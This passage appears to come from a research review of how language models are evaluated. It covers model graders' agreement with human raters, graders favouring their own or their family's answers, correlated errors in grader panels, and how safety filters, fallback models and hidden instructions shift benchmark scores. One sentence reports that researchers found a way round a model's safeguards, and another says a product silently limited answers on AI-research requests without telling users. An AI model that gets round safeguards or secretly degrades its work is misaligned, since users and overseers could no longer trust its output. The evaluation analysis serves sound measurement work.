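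Rao and Callison-Burch found that four model graders agreed more with each other than with people on each of seven sets of human ratings that used graded scales. The graders were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers and writes no text. Their average weighted kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 with each other and from 0.18 to 0.53 with people.

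Language models and people differed most in the exact marks they gave to essays by learners of English. People gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, while no language model did so in more than about 4%. The three models gave the same mark as people in 14% to 30% of cases, compared with 51% for individual human raters matched against each other. If all the models grade too severely, they will agree with each other and still be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. But on long answers to everyday questions, the models matched the human marks more often than individual raters matched their colleagues.

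### Marking students' work

Coursework allows a harder test because the human marks counted towards a degree. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They used 153 to choose each model's instructions and tested the models on the other 608. The table gives the rank correlation with human marks and the severity offset in points out of 100.

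| University | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.63 (−4.2) | 0.58 (−1.1) | 0.67 (−2.6) |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.43 (−3.4) | 0.35 (−1.8) | 0.34 (−2.8) |
| Nottingham | 0.46 (−3.7) | 0.44 (−0.8) | 0.43 (−2.9) |

Claude was the most severe marker and Gemini the least severe at all three universities, so the order of severity can hold when the type of work and the instructions stay the same. But GPT-5.4 was the best model for ranking students at Cambridge and the worst at the other two. Earlier studies of comparable marking found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between human markers. The models' correlations were within that range at Cambridge but slightly below it at the other two universities.

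All three models gave marks too close to the middle of the scale. When human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. The models marked work that humans had given less than 50 about 12 points too high, and first-class work (70 or more) about 12 points too low. Averaging the three models' marks didn't correct this because all three erred in the same way.

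Some of this squeezing may come from the human marks. An extreme mark often includes some luck, so a second human marker would also tend to give a less extreme one. Corsi and colleagues couldn't check this because they had only one final mark per assignment. Sunkavalli checked it by sorting the English essays by one rater's marks and comparing the models' marks with the other rater's. The squeezing remained in two of the four essay sets, was absent in one and was reversed in the last. It is therefore common across model families on some tasks, but not on all.

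Instructions that help one grader can make another less accurate. Giving Gemini 3 Flash the university's full marking criteria increased its average error by 1.3 points, while Claude and GPT-5.4 did about as well with or without them. In an earlier study described in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), ChatGPT-4 marked medical students' short answers too generously until the researchers gave it criteria written for each question.

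The largest effect of instructions comes from *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer-science exams that two people had each marked. On one exam, the best of 171 configurations had an average error of 1.64 points out of 35, while the two people differed by 2.61. But a short instruction to be a "strict grader" raised the average error of 14 of 17 open models to at least 8 points, and three of them stopped grading. On the other exam, the same instruction made ten models worse and improved seven that had been too generous.

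## Do graders overlook the errors they share with the model they mark?

A grader is likely to accept another model's false answer if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues measured how much this distorts scores, using the leaderboard data already used to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer. On HELM, they used the answers of each company's most accurate model as the key for marking all the other models. On Hugging Face, they did the same with the most accurate model of each base architecture.

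With such a key, a model earns a mark whenever its answer matches the grader's. It gains marks it doesn't deserve when both give the same wrong answer, and loses marks it does deserve when it is right and the grader is wrong. The error in its score is therefore

$$\text{marked accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = P(\text{same wrong answer}) - P(\text{model right, grader wrong})$$

In this made-up example, the grader answers 80 of 100 questions correctly.

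| | Weaker model, other family | Weaker model, same family | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Both right | 55 | 55 | 77 |
| Model right, grader wrong | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| Score with the grader's key | 64 | 67 | 81 |

The weaker models gain because they make many errors that can match the grader's and are seldom right where it is wrong. The weaker model from the grader's family gains more because more of its errors match. The stronger model loses 13 marks on correct answers that the grader marks wrong and gains only 4 from errors it shares with the grader. A perfect model would score 80, while an exact copy of the grader would score 100.

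Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards. Graders scored less accurate models too high, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture as the grader, and more accurate models too low. Such a grader would make weak models appear to hallucinate less than they do. The extra inflation for related models does not come from a preference for them, since the marks depend only on whether two answers match.

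The graders in this experiment never read the answers they marked. A real grader might notice a mistake it would have made itself, or accept one it would have avoided. GPT-4 did the latter on some of the mathematics questions that Zheng and colleagues gave it. A correct reference answer removes much of the problem, because the grader no longer has to rely on its own answer.

### Does a grader prefer its own answers?

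*Self-preference* is a grader's tendency to mark its own answers higher than their quality warrants. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) was an early test of it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then compared their own summaries with those by people and by the other two models. The graders weren't told who had written the other summary, and they were given each pair in both orders.

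Suppose GPT-4 and Llama 2 both compare the same two summaries, one written by each model. If they agreed about quality and had no bias, the probabilities they gave to their own summaries would add up to 1. For every pair of models, the sum was higher. This shows that each grader favoured its own summaries, but not why. The result would be the same if the two models graded by different standards and each wrote summaries that fit its own.

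Panickssery and colleagues suspected that graders prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove causation. They also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as their own. Their preferences showed no clear change on the other set, and Llama 2's showed no clear change on either.

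*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect of labels. Graders marked selections made by models rather than text written by them, so writing style couldn't affect the marks. Self-preference disappeared when the selections were unlabelled, but when they were labelled, graders gave higher marks to those labelled as their own and lower marks to those labelled as another's, regardless of which model had made them. Hiding the author's name is therefore an easy precaution, although it can't hide a recognisable style.

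### Separating preference from quality

A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) allows for this by subtracting a "gold" mark from the mark a grader gives its own answer. The gold marks came from three other models. If those models share the grader's errors, the subtraction will hide some of the grader's bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, also point out that when a grader gets a question wrong, it may be unable to tell which answer is right and may choose a wrong one whichever model wrote it. They took questions on which the grader's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the grader was to choose its own. Then they replaced the grader's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the rival's, and measured how likely the grader was to choose that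 one. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

They applied this test to four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The results for one family, Qwen2.5, on a set of open-ended requests show why the correction matters:

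| Size of grader (parameters) | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

When their own answer was worse, the smallest graders still chose it about half the time. They chose other models' worse answers about as often, so they were close to guessing. The larger graders made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes favoured their own answers. These results cover only one model family on one dataset, so they don't show that self-preference generally grows with size.

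Anyone who uses a grader to catch false answers should also look at the uncorrected figure, because a grader that accepts every model's wrong answers equally often has no self-preference but still misses errors.

### Preference for the same family

*Family preference* is the same tendency towards answers from other models in the grader's family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested for it with four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 requests, a grader from each family compared the answers from every pair of families, in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No model marked its own answers.

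Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that a grader from family $j$ gives to answers from family $c$, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. An obvious measure for family $f$ compares its grader's support for its own family with the same grader's support for the other three:

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c)$$

The trouble is that a family with good answers will score highly even if its grader is fair. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers fixed and change the grader:

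$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

The table shows both measures. Those in the last column for Llama and Gemma are calculated from the published support figures.

| Family | Support from its own grader | Support from the other graders | Family preference, in points | Obvious measure, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | about 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
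| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | about 6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | about 0 |

Qwen's and Yi's graders favour their own families equally. The obvious measure makes Qwen's grader look heavily biased and Yi's look fair because Qwen's answers were the best of the four families' and Yi's the worst. Across the four families, graders favour their own family by an average of 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that also relies on model graders.

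Differences in quality are unlikely to explain the family effect. For 248 of the comparisons, Awuni and colleagues had a verdict that two people agreed on, and controlling for it barely changed the effect. Familiarity may explain part of it. The graders assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own family, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%. The real preference may be larger than measured, because the researchers counted as ties the 55.4% of cases in which the graders changed their verdict when the answers swapped places.

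These are all open models from 2024, and results for other graders are mixed. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude graders gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral graders did not. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured personality traits in models' answers instead of quality. Replacing a Gemini grader with a Claude grader lowered the Gemini models' trait scores by 0.025 and raised the Claude models' by 0.016, relative to GPT models. These small shifts are consistent with graders favoring their own families.

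In their circuit-explanation study, Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the marks from two graders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly to limit self-preference. If GPT-5.4 gave a description from its own system too high a mark, that mark counted only if Gemini's was at least as high.

### How often do two models accept the same false claim?

A second model is useful as a check only if it rejects false claims that the first accepts. As given earlier, the share of false claims that both accept is $p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors.

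Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. The last column shows how many of the better model's errors the weaker one would catch by disagreeing.

| Correlation | False claims both accept | Better model's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | 0% |

The two models' shared error rate can't exceed 5%, the error rate of the better model. At that limit, the correlation between their errors is 0.69 rather than 1 because their error rates differ. With these error rates, even a correlation of 0.3 makes shared errors five times as common as they would be if the models' errors were independent.

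In the test of 15 open models by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted by only about one percentage point. One reason is that about half of the shared errors come from the term $p_1p_2$, which doesn't depend on the correlation. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so family is a poor guide to which pair will work well. On average, the less accurate model caught only about two fifths of the better one's errors.

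Two of the five families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average, which raised the error rates of pairs from different families. Without them, the correlation was still lower between families (about 0.30) than within them (0.36), but shared errors were again only about one percentage point less common. This comparison uses verdicts read from the models' internal activity. It may not hold for written verdicts, which Gorbett and colleagues didn't compare by family.

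They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. A model that accepts both "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. The method misses cases where both models reject the true statement and accept the false one, because those verdicts are consistent.

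*Chain-of-Models* (2026) gives more reason to choose a checker from another family. It tested models on questions with misleading cues, such as an appeal to authority. Adding a second Qwen model as a checker raised accuracy on the authority questions from 66.5% to 74.0%, but a checker from another family did better on three of the four kinds of cue. The best family depended on the cue.

### Does a panel help?

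If one grader is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a vote. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors. For $n$ graders with an average correlation of $\rho$, the *effective number of independent votes* is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Averaging $n$ correlated votes reduces random error only as much as averaging $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones. Nine graders count as nine independent votes if $\rho$ is 0 and as one if $\rho$ is 1. Adding graders cannot raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ above $1/\rho$.

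Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people chose. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine graders were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar graders would be worth only about 2.6.

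| Test | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Best single grader | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, but a user without an answer key wouldn't know which member that was, so a panel can still protect against choosing a bad grader. Unanimous labels were also less reliable than they appear. On the first set, all nine graders gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the graders' errors were independent, about 0.02% would be wrong.

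Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, which would make the graders look more alike in their mistakes than they are. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine graders were still worth only 2.67 votes. The last test in the table, which has a fixed answer key, gave the lowest number.

Choosing graders from different families didn't solve the problem. When Kohli kept only the best grader from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.93. The three most correlated pairs all came from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the graders to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, and weighting the votes by each grader's accuracy hardly helped.

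An earlier study, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), was more favourable to panels. It combined the verdicts of three small models from different families: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions with reference answers, the panel agreed with people more than GPT-4 did, with kappas of 0.76 to 0.91 compared with 0.63 to 0.84. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much.

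The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Verga and colleagues compared the panel mainly with GPT-4, which was a weak grader on this task. The panel's kappa was at most 0.014 higher than that of the best single grader on two sets, and slightly lower on the third. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on one set from 0.63 to 0.73, which closed most of its gap with the panel.

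Verga and colleagues did find that the panel treated models more evenly than GPT-3.5 did. When they compared each grader's scores for several models with human scores, the differences had a standard deviation of 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the panel. On one dataset, every model that served as a grader got higher marks from itself than from any other grader. A panel dilutes such biases because each grader favours a different model, but it can't remove an error that all its members share.

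### When every model is wrong

Even the effective number of votes leaves out something important. Suppose three graders, P, Q and R, give yes-or-no verdicts on four answers:

| Answer | Wrong verdicts in the first panel | Wrong verdicts in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | R |
| 2 | Q and R | Q |
| 3 | P and R | P |
| 4 | P and Q | P, Q and R |

In both panels, each grader is wrong twice and each pair is wrong together once, as independent errors would produce. The correlation is therefore 0 and the effective number is 3 in both. Yet a majority vote is right about only one answer in the first panel and three in the second. In the second panel, all three graders are wrong about the same answer, so choosing any of their verdicts on it would give the wrong result.

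Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often models all answer the same question wrongly. If all models are wrong on a share $\beta$ of questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than $1-\beta$. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could score above 94.8%, whatever their average correlation. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few of those could have faulty answer keys.

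How often every model fails on the same question also depends on the question's format. On a set of science questions with answer options, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When models had to answer without the options, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions, though they may have given different wrong answers. With options to choose from, at least one model in a large group is likely to pick the right one, if only by luck.

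Chen also tested all 455 panels of three that can be drawn from 15 models. On average, a majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the panel's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Panels did better when their members were about equally accurate, with three different models beating three tries from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

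### Panels in current use

Artificial Analysis, which publishes the AA-Omniscience results, uses panels of three graders for some of its other tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the panels are meant to reduce graders' bias towards answers from their own model or family. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, one panel (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) checks whether submissions meet a list of requirements, and another (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) compares pairs of submissions.

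In AA-Briefcase, a single grader from a panel of three decides each verdict, and the same grader always handles a given requirement so that results stay comparable between models. This spreads any family preference across three model families, but no other grader can overrule a mistake. It may also slightly disadvantage developers with no grader on the panel. If each grader favoured its own family by 6.7 points, the average in Awuni and colleagues' test, a Claude, GPT or Gemini model would gain about 2.2 points over a model from any other family, because a grader from its own family decides a third of the comparisons. In MLCR-AA, another of the company's tests, three graders vote and the majority decides.

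Graders that agree closely with each other can also all be too strict or too lenient. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 marked diagnoses from ten models without being told which model had made each one. The three graders agreed closely but were consistently stricter than panels of medical experts. The researchers could correct for this only because they had 300 expert scores for comparison. Kim and colleagues recommend a similar check against correct answers for every pairing of grader and model, since the same grader can score one model too high and another too low.

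## Is a result about a product a result about the model inside it?

A test of a chatbot measures the whole product, which sometimes includes a second model that answers in place of the first. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows how much this can change a score. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives it 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI also published a score of 55.56%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article about how independent testers handled the model. Fable 5 ranked second with the higher score and 94th with the lower one.

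The two scores differ only in how they treat questions that Fable 5 never answered. Small AI systems called classifiers check each request for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other sensitive subjects before it reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests. Through the programming interface, a flagged request gets a refusal unless the developer has turned on the same fallback. The higher score includes Opus 4.8's answers, and the lower one counts every refusal as a failure.

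### What the two scores measure

Neither score is Fable 5's accuracy, but together they put limits on it. The gap of 37.6 points consists of questions that Fable 5's filters refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the filters refused at least 37.6% of the questions. They can't have refused more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 itself answered 55.6% correctly. If $r$ is the percentage refused, then

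$$\text{accuracy on the questions Fable 5 answered} = \frac{55.56}{100-r}, \qquad 37.6 \le r \le 44.4$$

This gives an accuracy between 89% and 100%. The 55.56% therefore reflects the filters more than the model's knowledge of science. It is still the right figure for a developer who uses the programming interface without the fallback, while 93.18% is closer to what a user of Anthropic's apps would get.

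Filters can also distort a hallucination rate. A test that counts a filter's refusals as abstentions makes the model look cautious about questions it never received. If a fallback model answers those questions instead, the rate reflects both models. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with the fallback on before its release and found that Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. Those answers could have moved the net score by up to 9 points in either direction, which is more than Fable 5's 7-point lead over the previous best model. The real effect was probably much smaller, since Opus 4.8 would have had to get all of those questions right to add 9 points. The highest-scoring entry on the newer AA-Omniscience board, Claude Fable 5.2, also has "Default Fallback" in its label, so its score may include another model's answers too.

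Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks in about 8% of tasks across the ten tests in its general index, mostly on science questions. Anthropic put the figure for ordinary use at under 5% of sessions. An average user would therefore get answers from the second model less often than a tester did, and a biologist would get them much more often.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test of long professional tasks led by the University of California, Berkeley, reports a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% for tasks in which Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that Opus took over in about 15% of tasks, but the evaluators also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35%, so the two numbers may count different things. The lower pass rate for tasks in which Opus took over doesn't measure the effect of the fallback, because those tasks may have been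 harder to begin with. The paper's results table lists only the 22.0%, under the names Claude Code and Fable 5.

A fourth organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, didn't run its verified tests. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions.

Vals AI put both scores for the next version of the model on one page, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), in a table that also shows the scores for Fable 5.

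| Test | Model | Fallback answers counted | Fallback counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index (overall) | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a command line) | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench (keeping software services running) | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The overall index hardly changes, because few of its tasks trigger the filters. On SRE Bench, fallback models took part in 195 of 262 tasks, including 32 of the 60 that counted as solved, so the 22.90% score is mostly a result for Opus. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the other 67 tasks without a fallback.

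### One name, several sets of filters

Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters several times without renaming the model. After Amazon researchers found a way round its safeguards, the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that this classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

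The warning proved correct. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model before and after its return on two of the company's tests. On APEX-SWE, which tests software work, the score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve using a running system's records to find faults, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Scores for connecting software systems fell by only 2 points. On APEX-Agents, which covers tasks in law, banking and consulting, Fable 5 solved 243 of 480 tasks, compared with 246 in June. A general loss of ability would probably have affected all three kinds of work, so the new filter is the more likely cause.

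On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's own tests. By then the fallback model had also changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. A study of "Claude Fable 5" on medical questions could therefore get different answers in June and in August, even if the model inside had not changed.

Testers could find these fallbacks by searching the logs, but they had no way to notice another restriction at first. When someone asked for help developing advanced AI systems, the product limited Fable 5's effectiveness without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and decided to make the restriction visible after criticism. Such a small share would hardly affect a general test, but the restriction could have ruined a test of AI research skills.

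### Instructions, effort and search

Products also add instructions that the user doesn't see. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added one to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to make replies shorter. Anthropic says that this instruction, together with other changes to the instructions, made the code that Claude Code wrote worse, and that it withdrew the instruction four days later. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), summarising the company's account, puts the effect of that one line at 3% on an evaluation. The programming interface wasn't affected, so someone testing the same models there would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were complaining. Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the complaints at first.

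In March Anthropic had also lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. The effect of this setting depends on the task. In *JFinBench* (2026), a set of Japanese finance exams, Fable 5 scored 100.0% on one exam at maximum effort and 98.0% at low effort. Across the whole test, low effort used less than a tenth as many tokens per question. In Mobini and colleagues' test of GPT-5.5, low effort nearly doubled the share of references that had no match.

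Web or document search can change a hallucination rate more than any of these settings, but its effect is hard to isolate in a finished product. The comparison of legal research tools below is the best-known attempt to do so.

### Choice of model, tier and host

A product may also choose the model for each request, as with Fable 5's fallback. Users quoted by InfoQ (2026) reported that Claude Code sends parts of a job to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs.

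Which model a product uses can also depend on the user's subscription. At launch Anthropic included Fable 5 in its paid plans, so anyone who studied the free version of Claude that week was studying a different model.

The hosting company can affect a result even when the model is the same. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described a routing error that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. The error affected 16% of these requests on Anthropic's own service in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service. Two research teams using the same model in the same week could have got answers of different quality because they bought access from different companies.

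### The same model in different agent software

When a model works as an agent, software around it runs its commands, manages its files and controls what it sees next. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, a rival product. GPT-5.5 barely beat GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, an open agent program (21.1% to 20.5%), but passed more than three times as many tasks in OpenAI's own Codex (24.0% to 7.2%). GPT-5.4 may have worked badly with that setup of Codex. Sun and colleagues found that, among well-engineered systems, the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of software.

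Other tests found no such effect. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), whose tasks include transporting objects, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 26% of them in Codex and 25% in Claude Code. But the software did matter when a filter blocked a reply. Attempts with a blocked reply succeeded only 5% of the time in Google's Antigravity CLI, while in Claude Code they succeeded about as often as other attempts.

Even two products from the same developer can give different results. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* also lists scores for MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets. OpenAI's Astra passed 16 of the 101 tasks (15.8%) in Codex and 8 (7.9%) in ChatGPT. These counts are small enough that chance could explain some of the difference, but a reader who saw only one score would have no reason to expect a different one from the other product.

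### When the model changes under the same name

The best-known study of silent updates is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023). They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. GPT-3.5 improved over the same months.

An earlier draft of the study reported a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%, which many readers took as proof that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers in that test were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was working out the answer. The drop was real but mostly reflected a change in what the model said when it didn't know. Chen and colleagues then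 added composite numbers, and the fall shrank to 33 percentage points.

Developers now let programmers request a dated snapshot of a model, which prevents this kind of surprise. But the layers outside the model can still change. Mercor's scores fell because of a new filter, and Claude Code got worse because of an added instruction.

### What studies of products can support

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest study of news answers, deliberately tested products. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers that the free consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in late May and early June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common kind was missing, misleading or wrong sources, found in 31% of the answers, and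 20% had major accuracy problems.

This is good evidence about the answers people got when they asked those assistants about the news that spring, but much weaker evidence about language models. An assistant can attach the wrong source to a correct sentence because its search went wrong, the model misread a page, or the product displays links badly, and the journalists saw only the result. Gemini had significant problems, mostly with sources, in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant. On AA-Omniscience, where models answer from memory, Gemini models have been among both the worst and the best, so the 76% figure can't be applied to the model without its search system. The four products also weren't four separate models, since ChatGPT and Copilot both relied on models from OpenAI.

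The 45% also doesn't mean that AI hallucinates 45% of the time, because the problems included missing context and opinions not clearly separated from facts. An earlier BBC study had found significant problems in 51% of answers, compared with 37% in the BBC's own part of the 2025 study. That suggests the products improved within months, though we can't tell from these figures which part of them improved.

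Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, came closer to separating a product from a model. They put about 200 legal questions to research tools that search a legal database before answering, and to GPT-4, which had no such search. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

| System | Hallucination rate (share of all replies) |
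|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

The result refutes some legal publishers' advertising claim that linking a model to a legal database eliminates hallucinations. It also suggests that the database helps, but it can't show how much, because the tools may have used their own instructions and a different model from the one in the comparison. To measure the effect of the search alone, a researcher would need to run the same model snapshot with and without it.

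The study's first version tested Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters, because the company had not given the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. After critics said this was the wrong product for the study's questions, Thomson Reuters granted access, and the researchers added the Westlaw tool. It gave longer answers and hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, which left most questions without a complete answer.

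### What a report has to record

Medical researchers have written the most detailed rules for describing what a study tested. CHART (2025), a reporting checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice, includes the model's name, version and release date, the prompts, the dates and places of the queries, and whether the researchers used a website, an app or an API. TRIPOD-LLM (2025), a broader checklist for language models in health care, also includes the version, along with the training data's cutoff date.

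Fable 5 shows why a version alone isn't enough. The date separates the June filters from the July ones, and the route of access separates a product that substitutes another model from one that refuses. A report on such a model also needs the number of answers that came from somewhere else. Vals AI's page on Fable 5.1 supplies most of this:

| What to record | Vals AI's entry for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|
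| Date | 1 September 2026 |
| Provider | Anthropic |
| Settings | maximum effort, temperature 1.0, up to 128,000 output tokens |
| Other models that could answer | Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Tasks with help from them (SRE Bench) | 195 of 262 |
| Score with and without that help | 22.90% and 10.69% |

Leaderboards are less consistent. Snorkel AI's current board for Agents' Last Exam has columns for the model, effort setting and agent software, but the effort column is blank for several entries, including GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis says in its current rules that questions blocked by every available provider may lower a model's score, and calls the effect immaterial. That claim is plausible for a broad average, given how little the Vals Index moved, but would be false for a test like GPQA Diamond.

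Published studies have often recorded far less. Huo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 137 studies of chatbots' health advice and found that 136 had tested closed models without giving enough information to identify the version. Only 54 (39%) gave the date of their queries. For the other 83, readers can't even infer the probable version from the date.

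## How should several models be tested on the same task?

Two organisations can use the same questions and still run different tests. GDP.pdf, a test from the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks in which models answer professional questions about long PDF documents. Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks but prepares the documents differently and uses another grader.

| | Artificial Analysis | Surge AI |
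|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Text extracted from the PDF, plus page images if the model accepts them | The PDF itself, through the provider's document feature |
| Grader | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.5 Flash |

Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. If one model scored 45% in its version and another scored 50% in Surge AI's, the second model might be better. But the gap could also arise because the provider's software read the documents better than the extraction tool did, or because Gemini 3.5 Flash graded more leniently. Artificial Analysis avoids the document features because they are added on top of the model, so a score would partly measure the provider's product. Surge AI's scores are more relevant to a developer who plans to use those features.

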